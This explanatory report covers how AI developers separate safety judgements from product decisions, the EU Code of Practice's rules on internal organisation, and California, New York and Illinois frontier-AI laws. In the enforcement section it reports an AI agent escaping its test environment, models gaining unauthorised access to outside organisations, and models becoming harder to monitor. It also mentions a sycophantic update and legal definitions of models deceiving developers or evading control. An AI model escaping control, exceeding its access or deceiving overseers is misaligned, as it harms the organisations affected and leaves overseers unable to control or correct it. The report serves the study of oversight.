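# External mandates and reviews of AI developers' internal safety governance

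## Why require AI companies to separate safety judgements from product decisions?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They also judge whether their own models are safe enough to release. Many do so under a safety framework, a written policy on how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control. Internal separation means that the people who assess those risks do not answer to the people who build or sell the model.

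Banks and nuclear plants have worked under versions of this separation for decades, but AI companies mostly have not, at least on paper. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against risk management practice in older high-risk industries. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, and some may do more in practice.

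### An ambiguous test result

Suppose a company plans to ship a new model in nine days. Its safety framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and its test for this ability has a cut-off score. The model scores just below the cut-off in the standard run, but just above it when one tester gives it better tools and more attempts. The evaluation lead, who has to write down what these results mean, reports to the head of product, who is responsible for the launch date. She can record that the model scored below the cut-off in the standard run, which is true, or ask for three more weeks of testing.

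A safety judgement can go wrong without anyone lying. The employee who makes it may depend for her bonus, next promotion and standing with colleagues on someone who would like the model's risk to be judged below the threshold. A rival's recent release of a similar model can add pressure and even shift the standard, since Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, describes a structural conflict of interest in which safety teams come under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early.

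Even if nobody at the company cared about money or dates, people would still be bad at finding the defects in their own work. The evaluation lead's team designed the test, chose the prompts and decided which tools the model would get. If they missed a way of drawing out the model's abilities, they will probably miss it again when they interpret the score. Brundage and colleagues treat this limited understanding as a separate problem from incentives. They also mention groupthink, in which close-knit teams keep doubts quiet and explain warnings away. As evidence that new reviewers help, they point to government testers in Britain and the United States, who found safety issues before release that the developers then fixed. Those testers came from outside, though. A separate team inside the same company would share many of the first team's assumptions, so internal separation is probably better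 at reducing the influence of money and deadlines than at finding what the first team missed.

In 2025 OpenAI described a model update that had done well in evaluations and user trials, although some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. It shipped the update, later withdrew it and called the launch the wrong decision. The failure seems to have come more from missing information than from commercial motives, since even a fully independent risk officer would have had only the testers' unease as evidence of a problem.

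As models outgrow the tests, companies have to rely more on people's judgement, so it matters a good deal whom those people work for. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, had reached the top of the scale on most of the company's tests of autonomous work. Anthropic therefore based its judgement of the model's abilities mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR is a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought the release was right but that the system for making such decisions had broken down, and that every other company's system was worse.

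### Three lines and a board

Large companies in other industries commonly divide this work using the three lines model. The model appeared in banks around 2000 and spread quickly after the 2008 financial crisis. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, codified it in 2013 and revised it in 2020. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company could adopt it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out four roles that resemble it.

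The first line is the risk owner, the executive or team that runs the risky activity and must manage its risks. At an AI company, this means research leads and product managers, up to the chief technology officer or chief scientist. They know the most because they have the transcripts, know which tools the model had, and remember which tests they skipped for lack of time. But they see their own bias least clearly. The evaluation lead and the head of product are both in the first line, and nobody has to pass the two scores beyond the head of product unless a rule requires it.

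The second line is the risk monitoring function, which supports and challenges the risk owner without running research or products. Suppose the company has a chief risk officer. She has no launch to protect, so she can ask why the standard run is the one that counts and press for the longer test. However, Schuett repeats a warning from earlier research that people in the second line may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them. If the summary she receives gives the lower score and omits the higher one, she will approve the launch in good faith. The IIA also describes second-line roles as "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, and she and the head of product probably answer to the same chief executive.

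Internal audit, the third line, is a unit inside the company that checks whether controls work and reports to the board, not to management. It gives the board assurance, meaning an evidence-based opinion that a process is sound and that people follow it. The auditors would not rerun the weapons test or decide on the launch, but some months later they might check the records of the last five launches and find that in three of them the risk officer never received the less favourable score. Neither of the other two lines is well placed to notice this, since the fault lies in how they deal with each other.

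But audit findings come late. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies in other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year, and cites a figure of roughly 110 days between major AI model releases. At that rate, three models could ship between annual audits. Auditors may also lack the technical skill to recognise a weak test.

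The board sits above all of them. It can replace the chief executive and decides how much risk the company will accept, but its members have the least direct knowledge. Non-executive directors work part-time and, as Schuett notes, depend heavily on what executives tell them. Ordinarily, they would read one line stating that the model had passed. This is why the IIA describes internal audit as the board's "eyes and ears" and also allows a risk officer to report to the board directly. Directors learn of an ambiguous result only if someone outside the product chain knows about it and can report it to them.

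There is little evidence that the three lines model works, although it is common. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% reported that their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence he cites is a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones. That survey measured only perceptions, and it covered only the third line, internal audit. Companies with three lines have also had scandals, which counts somewhat against the model, although poor implementation could explain them. The case for applying the model to AI companies therefore rests mostly on reasoning about motives and blind spots, and on practice in other industries.

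### Independence on paper and in practice

A checking function's independence depends on its reporting line, its budget, its access to information, its power to delay a release, and the protection of its head from dismissal. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) include all of these except the power to delay a release as conditions for internal audit. The head of audit reports directly to the board. The board approves the budget, and a cut that leaves the auditors unable to do their job counts as impairing their independence. Auditors have unrestricted access to data, records, staff and premises, and late answers from managers count as interference. The board also authorises the appointment and removal of the head of audit, so an executive embarrassed by an audit cannot dismiss that person without the board's approval.

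That list deliberately excludes the power to delay a release, because internal auditors protect their independence by staying out of management decisions. The risk monitoring function or the board must therefore hold that power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar concern. It requires the people who check quality at power plants to have authority to identify problems and, in the rule that NRC (2009) quotes, "sufficient independence from cost and schedule" where these conflict with safety.

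Giving a risk officer this power creates a problem, because whoever approves releases becomes partly responsible for them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and deployment decisions and also oversees the safety framework, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the post belonged to the first line or the second. One solution is to let the risk officer hold a release, pending more tests or a board decision, but not order a release. If she cannot even hold a release, the head of product can ignore her objections, however well informed, even when the other four marks are present.

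A company can write all five into its charter and still not have them in practice. *The 3 Lines Model* (2023), published by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body for wholesale finance, lists things that go wrong at financial firms. Risk staff may have less seniority than the people they are supposed to challenge, or earn less for similar skills. Managers may override policy so often that everyone else stops taking it seriously. The list also includes firms that put independence above everything else and give a control to people who lack the knowledge to spot a problem. That seems a real danger in AI, where few specialists can interpret a borderline result on a weapons test and a company may want them all on its research teams.

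Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the US credit bureau that hackers breached in 2017. The company had risk registers and incident-handling policies, but the attackers got in through known vulnerabilities that its staff had not patched. An auditor who read only the policies would have found little to object to.

Organisation charts and charters are evidence of independence on paper, but evidence of independence in practice comes from records of how often the risk officer objected, what management did next, and whether any launch date moved. FMSB suggests that firms escalate every override to the next level of management and send a regular summary to the level above that. Even good records can be ambiguous, because a risk officer who has never delayed a release may have had no reason to, or may have learned that objecting is pointless. An outsider would have to interview people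 to find out which.

### Model evaluation, compliance review and adequacy review

When someone says that outsiders have "tested" or "audited" an AI company, the claim could refer to any of three activities.

A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, like the exercise that gave two scores in the story above. (Some writers, including Brundage and colleagues, also use "evaluation" for measurements of organisations.) An outside evaluator can do excellent work and still learn nothing about who read the results or what they did with them. Brundage and colleagues warn against treating tests of a model as a verdict on the company, since risk also depends on hardware, security and how people make decisions. For example, a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests does not stop anyone from stealing its weights, the numbers that make up the model.

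A compliance review checks whether a company did what it promised in its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines how outsiders could carry one out. Reviewers of the nine-day launch would ask whether the framework called for testing with better tools, whether the risk officer saw both scores, and whether the right person signed. The results would also inform the company's own leaders. Homewood and colleagues argue that the people who implement a framework know far more about it than nearly everyone else, including directors and senior managers, and that employees may tell a reviewer things they have not told management. The main weakness of such a review is that the company wrote the standard it is judged against. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate"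 attached to steps as serious as pausing development, and it is hard to show that a company has broken a promise worded that way.

An adequacy review assesses whether a company's safety framework, if followed, is good enough for the risk. This includes whether the cut-off is in the right place and whether the test could detect the ability at all. A company can follow a poor framework or break a good one, so passing a compliance review does not imply passing an adequacy review, or the reverse. Adequacy is harder to judge because it requires a view on how much risk is acceptable, and most companies have not stated theirs in measurable terms. METR's work on the Anthropic risk report was closer to an adequacy review than a compliance review, because it concerned whether the evidence supported the company's claim of low risk.

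### Two outside levers

Governments and other outsiders can influence these arrangements by mandating a structure or reviewing conduct. A mandate is a law, code or public pledge that commits a company to creating certain roles and specifies whom the people in them report to and what they may see. In a review, someone from outside examines what the company did when it faced a real decision. A mandate can move the evaluation lead out of the product reporting line before she runs the test, though a company might comply by changing only its organization chart. A review can establish whether anyone listened to her, but usually after the model has shipped and only to the extent that the company shares its records.

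## What does the EU Code of Practice require of a company's internal organisation?

The EU's rules on who judges risk inside an AI company come from a voluntary code based on a binding law, the AI Act. Article 55 of the Act covers companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. These companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The article doesn't mention risk officers, reporting lines or internal audit. The Act comes closest in recital 114, an explanatory paragraph that gives accountability and governance processes as one example of how to manage the risks.

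Few companies have duties under Article 55. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

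The European Commission published the Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, contains ten commitments, and Commitment 8 deals with internal organisation. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than if they showed compliance another way. However, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the chapter's list of objectives.

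Commitment 8 therefore has only indirect legal force. Fines are for breaches of the Act, which has no rule about risk officers. If a signatory put its head of product in charge of monitoring risk, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies, could stop accepting the Code as proof of compliance. To fine the company, it would probably still have to argue that the company had failed to assess or reduce its risks as Article 55 requires.

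The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply to them. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not on the list.

A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55 but must show "alternative adequate means" of meeting them. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers in Europe, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. On that reading, the Code is a benchmark even for non-signatories such as Meta. But a non-signatory could argue that a joint committee of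 researchers and safety staff controls risk as well as a separate officer would, and nobody has yet tested that argument in public.

### Four roles and one firm rule

Measure 8.1 requires signatories to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company. It lists four responsibilities, which correspond closely to the board and the three lines. Companies may divide them to suit their structure, but the measure also describes an arrangement that the AI Office will presume sufficient.

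| Responsibility | Arrangement presumed sufficient | Lighter version for small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of the company's risk processes | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body | One member of the board |
| Ownership: managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or head of product | None |
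| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who is not also responsible for research or product development | At least one executive with this task, and no explicit ban on other duties |
| Assurance to the board that the processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an internal audit function "or equivalent" and outside assurance "as appropriate" | The board assesses the processes periodically, for example by approving the company's own assessment of its framework |

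The only firm rule on separating roles is that the executive in charge of support and monitoring "must not also be responsible" for core business activities that may produce systemic risk, such as research and product development. Most of Commitment 8 depends on what is suitable or appropriate, but an outsider could check this rule against an organisation chart. Under this rule, the head of product in the story of the nine-day launch could not also be chief risk officer. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would be a harder case, because the Code does not settle whether approving a launch makes someone responsible for the product.

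The rule covers one executive's duties but not the reporting lines above or below her. She may report to a chief executive who is responsible for research, products and revenue, and the evaluation lead can keep her current place in the reporting structure. Under Measure 8.1 the risk owners manage the company's "systemic risk assessment and mitigation processes", while the presumed arrangement also has the monitoring executive "conducting risk assessments". Both executives therefore have grounds to direct the testing team. A company could satisfy the wording by leaving the testers under the head of product and having the monitoring executive's staff write a second assessment from whatever results they received. The testers would then still answer to the person responsible for the launch date.

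Commitment 8 also does not give the risk officer the power to hold a release. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, but the measure does not specify who makes that determination. The company must explain in its Model Report how it reached the decision, and must send the report to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market. The AI Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim report. An honest explanation should include any overruled objection, but the measure does not specifically require the company to record one.

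The chapter's technical rules might protect the evaluation lead better than a change of manager would, because they leave less to her judgement. Appendix 3 requires testers to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant malicious users could, so she could argue that the run with better tools is the one that counts. It also treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for designing, running and analysing most evaluations. When the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin that allows for tests having understated the model's abilities. The Model Report must include all results relevant to understanding the risk, so leaving out the higher score would break that rule whoever her manager was. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

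### Resources, risk culture and retaliation

Measure 8.2 requires a company's management bodies to oversee how staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge are allocated to people in the four roles. Computing power matters because a risk officer whose team cannot rerun a test has to trust the first team's result. The resources must be appropriate for the systemic risks, but the measure sets no minimum headcount or share of the budget. The internal audit profession's standards are stricter about budgets and access to records.

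Measure 8.3 requires companies to promote a healthy risk culture, so that the people responsible for systemic risk take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to it. The measure gives examples of such a culture. Leaders explain the safety framework to staff, and people can challenge decisions about risk. Those who assess risk have "sufficient independence" and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. Employees report in anonymous surveys that they know how to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so. Running such a survey every year would give a company evidence about independence in practice, but the Code does not require companies to run one or publish the results.

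The same list of examples includes protection from retaliation, which covers dismissal, demotion, legal action, bad evaluations and a hostile work environment. This protection applies to people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe. A risk officer who loses her job after objecting to a launch only in an internal meeting would have to rely on vaguer language about independence and open challenge.

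The Code protects outside evaluators more firmly than employees. Under Measure 3.5, companies promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test a released model and keep to certain conditions. Companies may not normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. The EU's whistleblower directive protects employees separately, and the Code leaves that protection intact. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute page, the drafters nevertheless described existing legal protections as limited and recommended a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has since launched a whistleblower tool and another for complaints.

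Small and medium-sized companies, and the slightly larger ones that EU law calls small mid-caps, can use the lighter arrangements in the table. This is reasonable for a firm with a handful of executives. However, companies qualify based on their size, regardless of how dangerous their models are. A small company with a very capable model could have one executive responsible for both product and risk monitoring, and a board that checks this arrangement by approving management's own assessment of it.

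### Who checks the company?

Measure 8.1 lists the levels of an organisation that can share the four responsibilities. It includes internal assurance providers, such as an audit function, and external ones, such as third-party auditors, only "if available". A company can therefore follow the general rule without an internal audit unit. But the presumption requires an internal audit function or an equivalent, so a company with neither loses it and may have to explain why its own arrangement is suitable. The requirement for external assurance is weaker still, because even the presumed arrangement includes it only "as appropriate".

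The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, and signatories accept that the AI Office should read the Code with that purpose in mind. After a string of serious incidents, the AI Office could plausibly argue that a company needed an outside auditor. But the Code has no trigger, such as a risk tier or a number of incidents, that would make outside assurance compulsory, so a company that had never hired an auditor would have a decent defence.

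Measure 1.3 comes closest to requiring a review of the company rather than its models. Signatories must assess their safety framework every 12 months after they put a model on the market. They must do so earlier if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or their adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined, for example after a serious incident or a near miss. The assessment combines an adequacy review with a compliance review. In the adequacy review, the company asks whether its processes suit the risks of its models, taking into account how it expects to develop and use them over the next 12 months. In the compliance review, it records any departures from the framework and the reasons for them, and plans remedies if it sees a risk of further departures.

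If the risk officer should have received the higher weapons score under the framework but never did, the adherence half ought to reveal it. But the measure doesn't specify who does the assessment. The board could assign it to internal auditors or an outside firm, or leave it to the head of product's own staff, who would then decide whether their boss had followed the rules.

Signatories also have no duty to publish the assessment or routinely send it to the AI Office. The AI Office automatically receives the unredacted framework and each update, with a log of what changed and why. The framework must describe how the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk, so officials can at least see the four roles on paper. They have to request anything more. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of the processes and key decisions in their risk assessments and to produce this information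 on request, so officials would have a basis for asking who had seen both scores.

The Code requires companies to use independent outsiders, but their job is to test models. Under Appendix 3.5, companies must have qualified external evaluators test a model for systemic risk, with two exceptions. The first covers a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model that already meets the Code's conditions. The second applies when a company has searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint anyone qualified. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

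These evaluators must not depend on the company financially, operationally or for management, and must reach their conclusions free from its control. The Code does not specify when an evaluator whose income comes from AI companies' fees becomes financially dependent on one of them. The company must give evaluators adequate time, computing power and access, including, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It must explain in its Model Report whether and how their input affected the decision to proceed.

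In the nine-day launch, such evaluators might well have reproduced the higher score. They might even have learned that the company already had it, since the company must give them past test results "as appropriate". But they would have no right to read the risk officer's emails or the board's papers, or to interview the evaluation lead about what her manager told her. Appendix 4.5 provides for independent security reviews where a company's own expertise is inadequate, but these cover protection against theft and sabotage, not launch decisions. A signatory could therefore go through every outside check the Code requires without any outsider examining whether its risk officer has any influence.

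### From the third draft to the final text

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) reports 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. The third draft had 16 safety commitments and the final version has ten, partly because some were merged. The commitment on responsibilities, resources and risk culture stayed almost word for word the same, but the checks around it changed.

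The most important change for internal governance was a narrower role for outside assessors. In the draft, companies committed to obtaining "independent external systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations" before release. The final text requires only the evaluations. In the final glossary, systemic risk assessment also includes deciding whether a risk is acceptable. If the draft used the term in the same way, outside assessors would have had a say in that decision, which is the one that pressure to meet a launch date is most likely to distort.

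Companies and campaigners had disagreed about external assessment. A lobbying submission in the German parliament's register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2504080025*, argued that the AI Act allows either internal or external testing, and that the Code should make outside assessment voluntary. An earlier submission, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, objected to giving evaluators computing budgets, engineering support and unrestricted access to models. The *Position Statement* from the think tank interface called for third-party assessment by default, exempting only companies that could find no qualified assessor in a four-week search.

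The final text falls between them. It requires outside testing and adequate resources for the testers, and its 20-day public call matches interface's four weeks. But it also exempts similarly safe models, which interface's proposal would not have allowed. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, welcomed changes in the third draft that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from outside assessment, but thought that whistleblower protection had shrunk since the first draft.

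The final chapter further weakened companies' commitment to that protection. In the third draft, non-retaliation was a separate commitment, and companies also promised to tell workers every year about an AI Office mailbox for such disclosures, if one existed. The final chapter instead lists non-retaliation as one example of a healthy risk culture. The new wording describes retaliation in more detail, so an employee's lawyer might find it more useful in some respects.

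Signatories to the third draft would have committed to giving the AI Office clarifications on request, "including via further documentation or interviews". The final chapter keeps the documentation but drops the interviews, another loss that has had less attention. Interviews matter because records alone may not show whether a risk officer felt able to object.

Other changes made the commitments stricter. Under the draft commitment on risk acceptance, companies would use their risk criteria "to inform the decision" on whether to proceed. Under the final version, they may proceed only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. The draft commitment on reviewing the framework mentioned only its adequacy, while Measure 1.3 of the final version also expressly covers adherence to it. The lobbying submission on the third draft also included a request to remove separate adequacy assessments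 for each model. The final version of the chapter has none under that name, but companies must still justify in detail in each Model Report why the model's risks are acceptable.

The final text has stricter rules than earlier drafts on what a company must decide before a launch, but looser rules on who from outside the company may examine how it made those decisions.

### Enforcement since August 2026

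Companies' duties began on 2 August 2025, but no one could penalise them for breaches until the European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. During that year, the AI Office received information from providers and held technical discussions with them on improving their risk practices, according to a Commission Q&A page. The Commission also says that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it.

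According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), a law firm's summary, the Commission can now demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to correct problems or reduce risks. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In September 2026, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists that the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, as reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

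The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained these powers. Mätzler notes that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions on Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. She did not name the recipients, but said that some providers had not received a request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for failing to reply.

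Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. The demands cover much the same subjects as the August requests, so some of these may be the same letters.

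Whether the Act covers such incidents is in dispute. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it applies to a model that escapes during testing. Signatories to the Code agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, and they must always consider loss of control as one of those risks. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act's scope. If the Act turned out not to cover models before release, the Commission would have much less leverage over the period when a company makes most of its safety decisions.

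In November the Commission sent both companies more questions. According to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked for information on reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Of the publicly described requests, the question about changed practices comes closest to internal governance. None of the descriptions mentions who monitors risk at these companies or whom that person reports to, though the requests themselves may cover this. Up to early December 2026, public accounts of enforcement against these companies describe requests for information and no fines.

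Staffing may limit how much further the AI Office can go. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the new powers began. The Code's drafters had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

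Pour Demain was also among the groups behind an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes. The signatories, who included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims. Their examples were computing power and evaluation results, and did not include the independence of the people who monitor risk.

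## What do the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require?

Three US states have passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, these laws bind companies directly, but they give companies more freedom to choose who judges risk. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York rewrote its law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, to match most of California's text. Illinois used the same template for the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Only the Illinois law requires companies to hire an outside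 auditor.

All three laws use the same thresholds. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. This is ten times the EU's threshold. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer, and it counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory can therefore count as large because of its parent company's revenue. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must publish basic facts about their models, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they do not need a safety framework.

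The laws also define catastrophic risk the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The weapons test in the story of the nine-day launch falls within this definition.

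### Describing internal governance

Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics, three of which concern who makes safety decisions. The company must describe how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house, how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and how it institutes "internal governance practices to ensure implementation" of everything else. New York asks for these descriptions "in detail", but otherwise the wording is almost identical in the three states.

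None of the laws requires a risk officer, an internal audit unit or a board committee. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the California bill, notes that the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. They have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The company in the nine-day launch could therefore probably satisfy the law by publishing a framework that accurately describes how its head of product reviews the test results, approves releases and decides when to call in outside testers. The EU Code would not allow a signatory to put the head of product in charge of monitoring risk.

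Describing a practice in a framework can still create an obligation, because a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty. If the framework promises that a chief risk officer will see every test result before a release, withholding one from her breaks state law, which would not be true of a voluntary pledge. However, the company chooses what to promise and can change the framework later, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. As written, the law could allow a company to drop the promise a week before a launch and explain the change three weeks after it. The penalty also gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found in existing frameworks.

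### What companies must report

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a model. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A company that used no outside evaluators can report that. Unlike the EU rule, the laws do not require a company to report all relevant results to the regulator, so a summary might mention only the standard run of the weapons test. That omission could break the separate ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and "below the cut-off in the standard run" might well qualify.

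Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months by default. These summaries are exempt from public-records laws.

All three laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but define them narrowly. Most categories require a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Such deception counts only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke it. Worrying test scores and launches over the risk officer's objection do not count as incidents.

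### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The evaluation lead and the chief risk officer would both qualify. A company may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or their superiors about what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The protection therefore covers someone who objects only in an internal meeting, whereas the EU Code explicitly protects only people who go to the authorities.

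A borderline score might not amount to a "specific and substantial danger". But a company that breaks its own framework violates SB 53, so the evaluation lead would have a stronger case if the framework clearly required testers to report both scores. If she sued, she would first have to show that her disclosure contributed to how the company treated her. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way anyway.

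Large developers must also run an internal channel for reporting concerns anonymously and send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. At least once a quarter, they must share the disclosures and their responses with officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses. This is the closest California comes to requiring a route to the board that bypasses product managers, although a quarterly summary could easily arrive after a nine-day launch was over.

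Illinois copies most of these provisions but not California's rule on the burden of proof. It adds its emergency management agency to the list of recipients for protected disclosures, and it amends its general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who discloses a violation in good faith. The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York must rely on general employment law.

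| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 |
| Who needs a framework | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same as California |
| Internal governance | Company describes its practices | Company describes its practices in detail | Company describes its practices, and an auditor assesses its internal controls |
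| Third parties | Company describes how it uses them | Same, in detail | Same as California, plus an annual independent audit |
| Deadline for reporting critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
| Whistleblower provisions | Anti-retaliation rule and anonymous internal channel | None in the Act | Anti-retaliation rule and anonymous internal channel |
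| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general, with the state emergency management agency |

### How California dropped its audit clause

California legislators tried twice to require outside audits. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to hire a third-party auditor to assess their compliance and created a state board to set auditing standards. Governor Newsom vetoed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes his objections that the bill covered only the most expensive models, could give the public a false sense of security, and applied stringent standards to even basic functions. The quoted passages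 include no specific objection to the auditor requirement.

SB 53 was a narrower bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030, and the committee passed the bill by 10 votes to 0. Legislators removed the audit requirement before the bill returned to the committee on 11 September 2025. The committee's analysis attributes the change to a need "to address opposition concerns", but doesn't link the audit clause to any particular opponent. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. Three others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless it was amended.

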